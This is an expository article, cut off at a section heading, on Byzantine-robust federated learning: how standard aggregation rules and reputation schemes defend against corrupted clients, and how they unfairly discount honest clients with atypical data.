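# Fairness and robustness trade-offs in Byzantine-robust federated learning

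## Federated learning, corrupted participants and two meanings of fairness

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. A server coordinates the training among participants called clients, which may be phones, hospitals, banks or other companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, which hold messages and photographs that are useful for training but that many people would rather not upload.

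The server therefore depends on updates that it cannot check against the underlying data. Some clients may be faulty or hostile, and one bad update can ruin the shared model. A server can protect itself by discarding updates that look suspicious, but honest clients with unusual data also send updates that look suspicious. Researchers have taken four broad approaches to this problem: judging each round without regard to earlier ones, keeping a record of each client, limiting how far any client can move the model without excluding anyone, and permanently excluding a client only on proof. To compare these approaches, we need to define what a corrupted client is, what the server can observe, and what counts as unfairness to an honest client.

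### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server first broadcasts the current parameters, w, to the clients taking part. Each client k then trains on its own data, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error there, and arrives at its own version w_k. It sends back the difference, Δ_k = w_k − w. The server combines these updates by some aggregation rule, adds the result to w, and starts the next round. In McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), the rule is a weighted average:

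w_new = w + Σ p_k Δ_k, with p_k = n_k / n

Here n_k is the number of training examples that client k holds and n is the total. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, list equal weights as the other usual choice. Under equal weights, a clinic with thirty patients counts as much as a hospital with two hundred.

A single bad update can defeat either kind of average. Suppose four clients with equal weight send updates for one parameter. Honest training gives 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, so the average is 1.0. If the fourth client sends −43 instead, the sum becomes −40 and the average −10, so the model moves in the wrong direction, ten times as far as it should. The fourth client could also make the average 500 by sending 1,997.

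Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general result that if the rule is any weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight λ_i, one client can force the outcome to be any vector U. If the attacker is client n, it subtracts the sum of the other clients' weighted updates from U, divides the result by λ_n and sends that. A small weight does not prevent the attack, since a client with 1% of the weight only has to send a larger vector. Hitting U exactly requires knowing what the others sent, but a client that only wants to wreck the model can ignore their updates and send enormous values. Blanchard and colleagues remark that the server could cancel the attack by setting the offender's weight to zero if it could detect which client that was, but this detection is most of the difficulty.

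### Corrupted clients and what the server can observe

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything. Every other client is honest, even if its data is unusual. The term "Byzantine" comes from an older fault model in distributed computing and covers accidents as well as malice. In *ByzFL*, a software library for testing defences, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) list hardware and software failures, corrupted local data and deliberate attacks as causes. A hospital with a miscalibrated scanner can therefore be Byzantine even if no one there intends harm.

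Theorists usually assume that Byzantine clients are powerful. Blanchard and colleagues, for example, assume that they know the aggregation rule and every other client's update, and that they can collude. But most analyses assume that Byzantine clients are a minority. The server has no access to their true number, f, so its defence has to be set for an assumed number, the declared tolerance, which may be higher or lower than f.

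According to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), the server has limited visibility because it typically has no demographic breakdown of a client's data and does not know how the model later affects the people concerned. McMahan and colleagues saw a privacy advantage in plain averaging. The server does not need to know who sent each update, so updates can be sent without identifying information, and it has no reason to store them after applying them. A defence that keeps a record of each client gives up some of that privacy.

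The number of clients taking part in each round also matters. A handful of hospitals can all report every time (full participation). McMahan and colleagues expected phones to volunteer only when charged, plugged in and on an unmetered connection, and their server picks a random fraction of the clients each round (partial participation). A small sample can have a much higher share of Byzantine clients than the population it comes from. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, worked through a federation of 200 clients, 15% of them Byzantine, in which each client has a 2% chance of joining a given round. About four clients then report at a time, and in more than 21% of rounds with any participants the Byzantine share reaches the one-third tolerance they had assumed. But a single attacker is enough to reach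 that share in a round of three, and breaching the tolerance does not always damage the model. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that when a majority of a round's participants are Byzantine, no rule that receives only the current round's updates can reliably tell them from the honest clients.

One remedy is to sample more clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) derives a sample size that keeps the number of Byzantine clients below a chosen bound in every round with a chosen probability. Experimenters often avoid the problem. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) had all twenty clients report every round because random selection might have produced a malicious majority. Results from such experiments apply more naturally to networks of hospitals than to networks of phones.

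### Heterogeneity

Honest participants send different updates because their data differ. This is called heterogeneity, or non-IID data (data that are not independent and identically distributed). Huang and colleagues distinguish two forms. Under label skew, clients have the same kinds of case in different proportions, as when hospitals specialise in different diseases. Under domain skew, the proportions match but the cases look different, as when cats in one photo collection have different coats from cats in another.

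Most experiments simulate label skew with a method that Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) detail in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. They divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. They drew each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over proportions that add up to one. A single number, α, controls the skew. As α grows very large, every client gets the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client holds only one class. Label skew hurts plain averaging even when nobody attacks. In the most skewed settings, plain averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, and a change to the server's update step raised this to 76.9%.

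Li and colleagues used a close variant with α = 0.1, a severe setting in which some clients have no examples of several classes. Such a split also fixes each client's data for the whole run, so a client that starts out unusual tends to stay unusual. An atypical honest client is an honest client whose updates stay far from the others' for this reason.

Simulated clients are a rough substitute for real ones. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found that fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the field that motivated them. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) contrasts the usual 20 to 100 synthetic clients with real medical federations of four to six institutions. In one of these, which uses images of skin lesions, the largest centre holds 53.4% of the training images and the smallest holds 1.9%.

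### Five standard attacks

The same few attacks recur across experiments. In label flipping, a corrupted client trains as instructed but on false labels. In a ten-class problem, for example, every 0 becomes a 9, every 1 an 8, and so on. In sign flipping, the client reverses its honest update, which pushes the model towards greater error. In a noise attack, it adds random numbers to the update or replaces the update with them. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced inner-product manipulation, in which the client sends a negative multiple of the honest clients' average update to turn the aggregate against the direction of improvement. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the attack of the same name (ALIE), which shifts each parameter away from the honest mean by a small multiple z of the honest standard deviation, so that the false update stays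 within the honest spread and is hard to detect.

The effect of inner-product manipulation depends on the size of the multiple. With five attackers among twenty clients, a multiple of 0.5 leaves the plain average pointing the right way at 62.5% of its honest length, while a multiple of 100 reverses it and makes it much longer. Li and colleagues tested both. The large multiple is easy to spot, whereas the small one does little to plain averaging but keeps the malicious updates close enough to the honest ones to cause problems for distance-based defences.

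ALIE is the attack most relevant to honest outliers. In the earlier example, the honest updates of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.16, so an attacker using z = 1 sends 0.84. The honest client at 0.8 is further from the mean than the attacker, so a distance-based test would flag that client before the attacker. Greater heterogeneity widens the spread and lets the attacker move further from the mean. Even an update this close to the honest ones can do large damage. Baruch and colleagues found that with 20% of participants corrupted, the attack cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%.

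### Performance fairness and exclusion fairness

Work on federated learning most often uses "fairness" to describe a property of the finished model. Performance fairness is how evenly that model serves the honest clients. Taik and colleagues give two common measures, the variance of accuracy across clients and the accuracy of the worst-served client or group. Exclusion fairness is how evenly mistaken flags and exclusions fall across honest clients during training. It is related to what Taik and colleagues call participation fairness, which mainly concerns which clients the server invites to a round. The two differ because the server can invite a client to every round and still discard all its updates.

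Malkani's results on heart-disease records show that how much a model learns from a client's data and how well it serves that client do not always go together, although a model that never learns from a client's data might be expected to serve that client badly. Four hospitals trained a simple model with no attacker present. Malkani compared several rules for combining their updates, including averaging and the median, which takes the middle value for each parameter. Switzerland, the smallest hospital, had 30 training patients and sent the most distant updates.

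| Rule | Average accuracy | Worst-served hospital | Switzerland's influence, relative to its nominal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 70.9% | 66.6% | 1 (by construction) |
| Average, weighted by size | 74.3% | 63.0% | 1 (by construction) |
| Median, equal weights | 72.8% | 69.8% | 0.49 |
| Median, weighted by size | 73.8% | 58.8% | 0.00 |

The equal-weight median halves the influence of the most atypical hospital and still gives the best result for the worst-served one. Size-weighted averaging excludes no hospital but leaves the worst-served one almost seven points lower. This is partly because the hospital that loses influence need not be the one with the lowest accuracy. The worst-served hospital was Hungary under equal-weight averaging and the American Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital under size-weighted averaging. The size-weighted median does badly on both measures.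 The dataset is small (Switzerland has 16 test patients) and reduced influence is milder than exclusion, so the table supports only the modest conclusion that good performance fairness is not evidence of good exclusion fairness, and that studies reporting only one have not measured the other.

### Detection and false identification

Measuring exclusion fairness requires counting errors. A test flags a client's update in a given round if it classifies the update as suspicious. The detection rate is the share of Byzantine updates that the test flags. The false identification rate is the share of honest updates that the server flags or excludes. Either rate alone can be misleading, because a test can achieve perfect detection by flagging every update or avoid false identifications by flagging none.

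Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured how often defences reject Byzantine submissions and high-error honest ones, in a setting where fairness and robustness conflict sharply. The training they studied pursues performance fairness by enlarging the updates of clients on whose data the model still has high error. H-nobs, an existing defence, filters updates by size, the same quantity that the fairness method increases. Across four datasets, it rejected 61% to 69% of Byzantine submissions, but also 22% to 36% of the fifth of honest submissions with the highest error. Another defence, BOBA, rejected at most 6% of those honest submissions but only 14% to 37% of the Byzantine ones. Sun and colleagues' own method rejected 86% to almost 100% of the Byzantine submissions and at most 10% of the high-error honest ones, but it relies on a small set of trusted labelled examples that a server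 may not have.

These rates depend directly on the declared tolerance. Sun and colleagues' method rejects as many submissions as the number of attackers the server has declared, so when there are fewer attackers than that, it must reject some honest clients. In a single test run, they kept the declared number at four and reduced the true number from four to zero. Accuracy held steady, but the share of honest clients' fairness-weighted influence that passed the screen fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case.

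A pooled rate can also hide which honest clients are wrongly flagged. For example, a test might flag an attacker in 80% of rounds, a typical honest client in 10% and an atypical honest client in 60%. These three rates are invented for illustration, and later calculations reuse them. In a hypothetical federation of 10 attackers, 80 typical honest clients and 10 atypical ones, all reporting, the test flags on average 8 attackers, 8 typical clients and 6 atypical clients per round. Its false identification rate is 14 out of 90, or about 16%, which matches the rate for neither group of honest clients. The atypical clients make up a ninth of the honest population but receive three sevenths of the false flags.

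## The case for judging each round on its own

A server that takes this approach aggregates each round's updates with a fixed rule, applies the result to the model and keeps nothing else. Its advocates can point to proofs that hold in each round regardless of earlier ones. The rule needs only the list of updates, so a phone that joins once gets the same treatment as a hospital that reports every time, and the server can preserve the anonymity that McMahan and colleagues valued. An attacker gains no advantage from behaving well for a hundred rounds, because the server keeps no record of it. An honest client that the server wrongly drops carries no penalty into the next round, but if its data are atypical, the rule may well drop it again, since the data will not have changed.

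### Medians and trimmed means

The simplest robust rules treat each parameter of the model separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two of them in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. One is the coordinate-wise median, the per-parameter median that Malkani tried on the heart-disease records. The other is the trimmed mean, in which the server removes a fixed fraction of each parameter's values from each end, usually f values per end, and averages the rest. If fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, the median stays within the range of the honest values.

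Yin and colleagues remark that a server which always outputs zero is immune to attack and also useless, so what matters is how much accuracy a rule gives up for its robustness. Suppose that n clients hold N examples each and that a share α of the clients is Byzantine. Leaving aside constants and the number of parameters, they showed that the trimmed mean learns the model with an error of about

α/√N + 1/√(nN)

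The first term is the error the attackers add, and the second is ordinary sampling error, which would remain if every client were honest. With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, the two terms are equal. No algorithm can improve on this order of error for the class of problems studied. But the result assumes that all honest clients draw their data from one distribution, so it doesn't cover honest clients whose data is atypical.

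### Rules that compare whole updates

Other rules use distances between complete updates. The geometric median is the point v that minimises the sum of distances Σ‖v − x_i‖ to the clients' updates x_i. The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances, so one remote update can move it arbitrarily far. With unsquared distances, every update pulls equally hard, however far away it is. The geometric median has no formula, so the server approximates it iteratively. For a single parameter, it equals the ordinary median.

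Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's update. They first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat this. One sends an extreme vector, which moves the average of all the updates far away, and the other sends that average and wins. The server could instead search for the n − f updates that lie closest together, but the number of groups to compare grows exponentially. Krum avoids both problems by scoring each update only against its nearest neighbours:

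s(i) = Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates x_j closest to x_i

The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The proof requires n to be at least 2f + 3 and assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and agree closely. With 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, the signal common to the honest updates must be more than about 9.5 times as large as a single update's typical deviation from it. That signal shrinks as the model improves, so the proof only guarantees that training reaches a region where the error is nearly flat.

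Multi-Krum uses more of the honest clients' updates. The server selects an update with Krum, removes it from the list, repeats this until it has m updates, and averages them. The proof requires n − m to exceed 2f + 2. Another version needs less computation because it calculates the scores once and averages the m best updates, but Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the guarantee also holds for this version.

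Bulyan addresses a weakness of distance-based rules in large models. Suppose two honest updates differ by 0.001 in each of a million parameters. The distance between them is 1, so an attacker can change a single parameter by 1, a thousand times the normal difference, and appear no farther away than an honest client. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) proposed a two-stage remedy in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values nearest their median. This reduces how far an attacker can shift any one parameter to the order of 1/√d in a model with d parameters, but it requires at least 4f + 3 clients.

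Small federations can fall below these minimums. To tolerate one attacker, Krum needs five clients and Bulyan seven, while the medical federations that Malkani describes have four to six members. Experimenters sometimes use the rules below the minimum anyway. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, simulated four airline operators, one of which planted a hidden trigger that made failing engines look healthy. The trigger worked 94.9% of the time under plain averaging and about a tenth as often under Krum. When two of the four operators colluded, Krum still resisted the attack, while the median and the trimmed mean failed completely. These results are encouraging for Krum, but no theorem covers either case, and none could cover the second, because half the clients were Byzantine.

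### Krum by hand

To see how these rules treat an atypical honest client, suppose six clients send updates for one parameter and the server assumes f = 1. Krum then compares each update with its 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours. Clients A to D are honest and typical, E is honest but atypical, and F is the attacker.

| Client | Update | Distances to the three nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
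| A | 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.11 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.17 |
| D | 1.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.45 |
| E (atypical) | 2.2 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 3.08 |
| F (attacker) | 1.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.09 |

The attacker has the lowest score, so the server applies the attacker's update and drops all five honest ones. If the server instead averages the five best scoring updates, as in the version of Multi-Krum that needs less computation, it drops only client E. The honest updates average 1.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so sending 1.0 amounts to the known ALIE attack with z at about 0.6.

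The rules look much better if F sends −43 instead:

| Rule | F sends 1.0 | F sends −43 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.25 | −6.08 |
| Median (here also the geometric median) | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 1.125 | 1.075 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Average of the five best Krum scores | 1.06 | 1.30 |

Every robust rule stays close to the honest average of 1.3 under the crude attack, and averaging the five best-scoring updates recovers it exactly. Under the subtle attack, every robust rule does slightly worse than plain averaging, because the attacker adds little error and most of the loss comes from ignoring or discounting E. E therefore bears most of the burden of protecting against attacks in this example.

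### Dropping clients and dropping coordinates

Krum keeps one client's update in each round and discards the rest, so exclusion doesn't imply that a client is suspect. To count flags, a server would need a further test, such as a threshold on the scores. The median and the trimmed mean discard individual values rather than whole updates. If the server trims f values from each end, it discards 2f values per parameter. At most f of these can come from attackers, so at least f are honest. A hospital with unusual data might lose its influence only on the parameters where its values are unusual. If its values are extreme on every parameter, it loses all its influence, as it would under Krum.

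The distinction also affects which faults a rule can withstand. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers corruption that affects different parameters in different clients' updates. Every update may then contain some bad values, leaving no clean update for Krum to choose, and the paper proves that Krum fails in this setting. Most of the values for each parameter are still good, which is enough for a coordinate-wise median.

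Coordinate-wise rules can lose information in a way that whole-client rules do not. Suppose three honest clients each hold one class of data and send (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Their average is (1, 1, 1), and by symmetry so is their geometric median. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change, even though the server has not singled out any client to exclude.

### Closeness to the honest average

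Researchers now compare these rules by a common standard, which Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced under the name (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F meets it if, for any updates x_1, …, x_n and any group S of n − f clients,

‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖x_i − x̄_S‖², summed over the clients i in S

where x̄_S is the group's average. In words, the squared error of the output is at most κ times the variance within the group. As Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, explain, the bound has to hold for every such group because the server does not know which one is honest. A smaller κ is better.

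The standard concerns only the distance between the output and the honest average, so the server does not have to identify anyone correctly. In the worked example, Krum's squared error was 0.09 and the honest variance was 0.248, a ratio of 0.36. The proven coefficient for Krum with six clients and one attacker is 7.5, so Krum was well within its guarantee even though it chose the attacker and dropped every honest client.

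*Fixing by Mixing* provided coefficients for the main rules, and Chen and colleagues list them with their constants. The last column gives their values for 17 clients, four of them Byzantine.

| Rule | κ | n = 17, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8.7 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 3.9 |
| Best possible | at least f/(n − 2f) | 0.44 |

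The trimmed mean's coefficient is zero when f is zero, since the server then trims nothing and takes the plain average. Krum's coefficient is always at least 6 and the medians' at least 4, so the theory allows these rules to miss the honest average even when every client is honest, and in practice they do. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that if slightly more than half of the clients send +1 and the rest send −1, the average is near zero but Krum and both medians output +1. They also trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST with 20 honest clients and no attackers, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the clients' data were alike, every rule reached about 98% accuracy or more. When the data differed between clients, plain averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell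 to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%, because the models trained with these three rules had learned to recognise the most common digits but not the others.

Blanchard and colleagues might not have called this a failure of their rule, because they listed biases in how data are distributed among participants as one practical cause of Byzantine failure, alongside stalled processes. On that view, a client with unusual data is a fault to mask, and Krum masks it. This makes sense in a data centre, where the operator wants each machine to hold a random sample. When hospitals collaborate, however, the unusual data may be part of the reason for collaborating.

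The guarantee also applies to only one round at a time. Karimireddy and colleagues note that attackers can ruin the model over many rounds by adding a small bias in the same direction each time. The bias is hard to detect in any single round, but the error accumulates.

### Why heterogeneity sets a floor

No rule can make κ arbitrarily small. Suppose ten clients report, of whom two may be Byzantine. Eight send 0 and two send 10. If the two that sent 10 are attackers, the honest average is 0. If they are honest and two of the other eight are attackers, the honest average is (2 × 10 + 6 × 0)/8 = 2.5. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so its output must be off by at least 1.25 in at least one of the two cases.

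The definition of (f, κ)-robustness determines which error the server must accept. The eight clients who agree might be the entire honest group, and their variance is zero, so the bound requires an output of exactly 0. If the other two are honest, the squared error is 6.25 and the honest variance is 18.75. The ratio is one third, which is the minimum f/(n − 2f) for these numbers. A rule that meets the standard must therefore ignore two clients who may be honest. The same holds for any group of up to f clients when the n − f others all agree.

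Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, extended this kind of argument from a single round to the finished model. They describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B. Each honest client's data imply a gradient, the direction in which its own error rises fastest, and the variance of these gradients may be at most

G² + B² × (size of the average honest gradient)²

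G measures disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, and B measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. Earlier theory used G alone, which fails to cover even simple least-squares regression. The new proof constructs two scenarios that look identical to the server but have different honest clients, and therefore different best models. For a broad class of bowl-shaped error functions, it follows that no algorithm can give any guarantee unless the Byzantine share f/n is below 1/(2 + B²), and that the remaining error is then at least proportional to

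G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

When B = 0, the limit on the Byzantine share is the usual one half. When B² = 2, it falls to one quarter, and doubling the share from 10% to 20% makes the minimum error six times as large. An experiment tested whether real training breaks down this early. Each of ten honest clients had images of a single digit, and between one and nine sign-flipping attackers joined them. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, each applied after nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients.

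In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) divide the final error into an optimisation part, which shrinks as clients compute more gradients, and a Byzantine part, which sets a floor that more training cannot remove. This floor is at least of the order of √(ρδ) × ζ, where δ is the share of Byzantine clients the server allows for, ζ measures data heterogeneity and ρ measures how far the chosen aggregation rule falls short of perfect robustness. For the non-convex problems typical of neural networks, they designed a method that comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible result on both parts. Better aggregation rules can therefore improve the worst case only slightly.

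The lower bound in *Robust Distributed Learning* applies to any algorithm, including one that keeps a record of past rounds, so it is not an argument against judging each round on its own. If two clients send 10 in every round and the others send 0, the server learns no more from a hundred rounds than from one about whether those two are attackers. A record can help only when attackers and atypical honest clients behave differently over time.

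### Averaging before applying the rule

The rules in use still fall well short of the floor, and their defenders have responded by making the updates more alike before applying the rules. The reason, according to González and colleagues' account of the ByzFL library, is that robust rules can discard honest updates as outliers when clients have very different data.

In bucketing, a method from Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a rule such as Krum to the averages. Because honest clients are regrouped at random each round, the rule is less likely to ignore the same data repeatedly. Averaging also reduces the variance between honest groups by a factor of s. But one attacker contaminates its whole group, so the Byzantine share can rise by the same factor. With 20 clients, two attackers and groups of two,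 up to two of the ten averages are bad, or 20% instead of 10%. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that groups of two can therefore halve the share of attackers that a rule withstands, from 50% to 25%.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the aggregation rule to these averages. A rule with coefficient κ has a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f) after mixing. This bound shrinks towards zero as the number of attackers does, whereas the coefficients of Krum and the medians alone do not.

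Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data (a Dirichlet α of 0.1). They ran five attacks, including mimic, in which all the attackers copy one honest client to give its data too much weight. The table shows the highest accuracy each combination reached during training under its most damaging attack. Undefended training without attackers reached 98%.

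| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing improves every rule's worst case by a wide margin. Bucketing improves the worst case for three of the four rules but worsens it for the geometric median, although bucketing with the geometric median scored best of all under some individual attacks. Allouah and colleagues blame the shuffling, because an unlucky draw can spread the attackers over as many groups as possible.

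The theory does not fully explain these gains. Wang and colleagues point out that the bound for mixing improves on the original rule's only when the Byzantine share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. In this experiment the share was almost a quarter, and mixing worsens Krum's bound from 8.7 to about 24 even though its accuracy rises by 60 percentage points. The worst-case constants are evidently loose, so κ is a poor guide to which combination will work best. The server kept no record of earlier rounds, but the clients carried information forward, because each sent a running average made up of 90% of its previous average and 10% of its new gradient. This suits hospitals better than phones that join once.

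Higher accuracy does not show that atypical clients regained their influence. In the six-client example with the subtle attack, each update's five nearest neighbours include every client but one. E is the one left out for A, B, C, D and the attacker, so those five all receive the same average, 1.06, while E receives 1.34. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all output 1.06, which is further from the honest average of 1.3 than the median or the trimmed mean was without mixing. E has no influence on this result, and the attacker has a fifth of the influence. Bucketing does a little better. Over the 15 ways of pairing six clients, the median of the three pair averages has a mean of 1.16, against 1.10 without bucketing, but it varies from 1.0 to 1.3 depending on the pairing. E's pair always has the highest average, so it is never the median. In a model with many parameters, the clients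 will not all have the same furthest neighbour, and mixing can then bring in data that Krum alone would discard, but a client that is far from all the others in every round gains much less.

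## The case for keeping a record of each participant

An honest client can look suspicious in a single round by chance, because clients often train on random samples of their data and an unusual sample can produce an update far from the others. These deviations average out over many rounds, whereas an attacker has to keep sending harmful updates to keep damaging the model. A server that keeps a record of each client can therefore wait for more evidence before excluding anyone.

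In the invented example from earlier, the test flags an attacker in 80% of rounds and a typical honest client in 10%. A server that acts on a single round therefore has a 10% chance of excluding the honest client. If the server instead excludes only clients flagged in at least five of ten rounds, and a client's flags are independent across rounds, that chance falls to about one in 600, while the chance of catching the attacker rises to 99.4%. Adjusting the threshold of a single-round test would normally improve one of these rates and worsen the other.

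Assuming that flags are independent across rounds is reasonable when they come from unlucky samples, but not when they come from a participant's unusual data, because those data don't change. It remains open whether a record corrects or repeats that kind of error.

Karimireddy and colleagues described a slow attack that repeats a small bias every round. A record can also expose this attack, because it lets the server look at the total across rounds.

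The server can learn different things from a record of verdicts and a record of updates. A record of verdicts stores the outcome of each round's test, which may take only two counts per client. A record of updates stores the updates themselves or a running sum of them. This takes as much space as the model and exposes more about the client's data, but it preserves the size and direction of each deviation. It may therefore show a steady drift by an attacker that narrowly passes the test in every round, which a record of verdicts would miss.

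### Counting good and bad rounds

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, proposed Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), which keeps a record of verdicts on each client. Each round begins with a similarity test, in which the server averages the clients' models and calculates the cosine similarity between this average and each client's model. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server then finds the mean, median and standard deviation of these similarities.

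If the mean similarity is below the median, a few dissimilar clients are probably pulling it down, and the server flags clients more than ξ standard deviations below the median. Otherwise it flags clients more than ξ standard deviations above the median, because attackers who send very large updates can dominate the average, which then resembles their models more than the honest ones. The server drops the flagged clients, recalculates the average and repeats the test until it flags no one. The threshold ξ starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 with each pass to limit false identifications.

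The server then updates its estimate of how often each client sends good updates. It expresses this estimate as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters α₀ plus the number of good rounds and β₀ plus the number of bad rounds. Muñoz-González and colleagues set α₀ and β₀ to 3, as if the server had already seen three good rounds and three bad ones. After g good rounds and b bad ones, the average of the distribution is

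p = (3 + g) / (6 + g + b)

In each round that the client passes, its weight in the average is proportional to p times its number of training examples. The server permanently blocks the client once the distribution gives a probability above 95% that the client's true rate of good updates is one half or less.

The table follows an attacker whose updates fail the test in about 80% of rounds.

| Round | Verdict | Beta parameters | p | Probability that the true rate is at most one half |
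|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3, 3 | 0.50 | 50.0% |
| 1 | Bad | 3, 4 | 0.43 | 65.6% |
| 2 | Bad | 3, 5 | 0.38 | 77.3% |
| 3 | Good | 4, 5 | 0.44 | 63.7% |
| 4 | Bad | 4, 6 | 0.40 | 74.6% |
| 5 | Bad | 4, 7 | 0.36 | 82.8% |
| 6 | Bad | 4, 8 | 0.33 | 88.7% |
| 7 | Bad | 4, 9 | 0.31 | 92.7% |
| 8 | Good | 5, 9 | 0.36 | 86.7% |
| 9 | Bad | 5, 10 | 0.33 | 91.0% |
| 10 | Bad | 5, 11 | 0.31 | 94.1% |
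| 11 | Bad | 5, 12 | 0.29 | 96.2% |

The server blocks this attacker after round 11. A typical honest client with one bad round in ten has parameters 12 and 4, which give a p of 0.75 and a 1.8% probability that its true rate is at most one half. If both clients passed the test after ten rounds, each of the honest client's training examples would count 2.4 times as much as each of the attacker's.

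The fastest possible block takes about six rounds. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the minimum as five, but five bad rounds in a row bring the probability only to 94.5%, just under the threshold, and a sixth brings it to 96.7%. Blocking takes longer with larger starting values, and with α₀ and β₀ at 10 it takes at least nine rounds. Smaller values catch attackers sooner but make it easier to block honest clients by mistake. A verdict from the first round counts as much as one from the latest, unlike in systems with a forgetting factor.

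The record also affects the test. The server compares each client to an average weighted by p, so a client with a poor record has less influence on that average.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested AFA on three image datasets and one of spam emails, with 10 or 100 clients, 30% of them bad. The bad clients sent large random changes, trained on false labels or trained on noisy inputs. With 10 clients and false labels on MNIST, AFA's error was 3.0%, compared with 8.5% for plain averaging, 11.6% for the coordinate-wise median and 79.0% for Multi-Krum. Across 32 combinations of dataset, number of clients and attack (or no attack), AFA did significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and significantly worse in one. It blocked every bad client on three of the four datasets, usually within ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, it blocked only 20% of the clients with noisy inputs in the 10-client tests and 2.7%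 in the 100-client tests, but these clients barely harmed the model.

The experiments provide little evidence about atypical honest clients, because Muñoz-González and colleagues divided the data equally and at random and reported detection results only for the bad clients. They even describe clients whose data differ from the majority's as ones the similarity test should catch. The experiments also compare complete methods, so they do not separate the record's benefit from the similarity test's. The record's most obvious benefit is less communication, because the server stops sending the model to blocked clients. This cut traffic by 28.5% when the bad clients sent large random changes.

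Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks might still get past AFA. If an attacker passes the test every round, its p only rises.

### Adding up the updates

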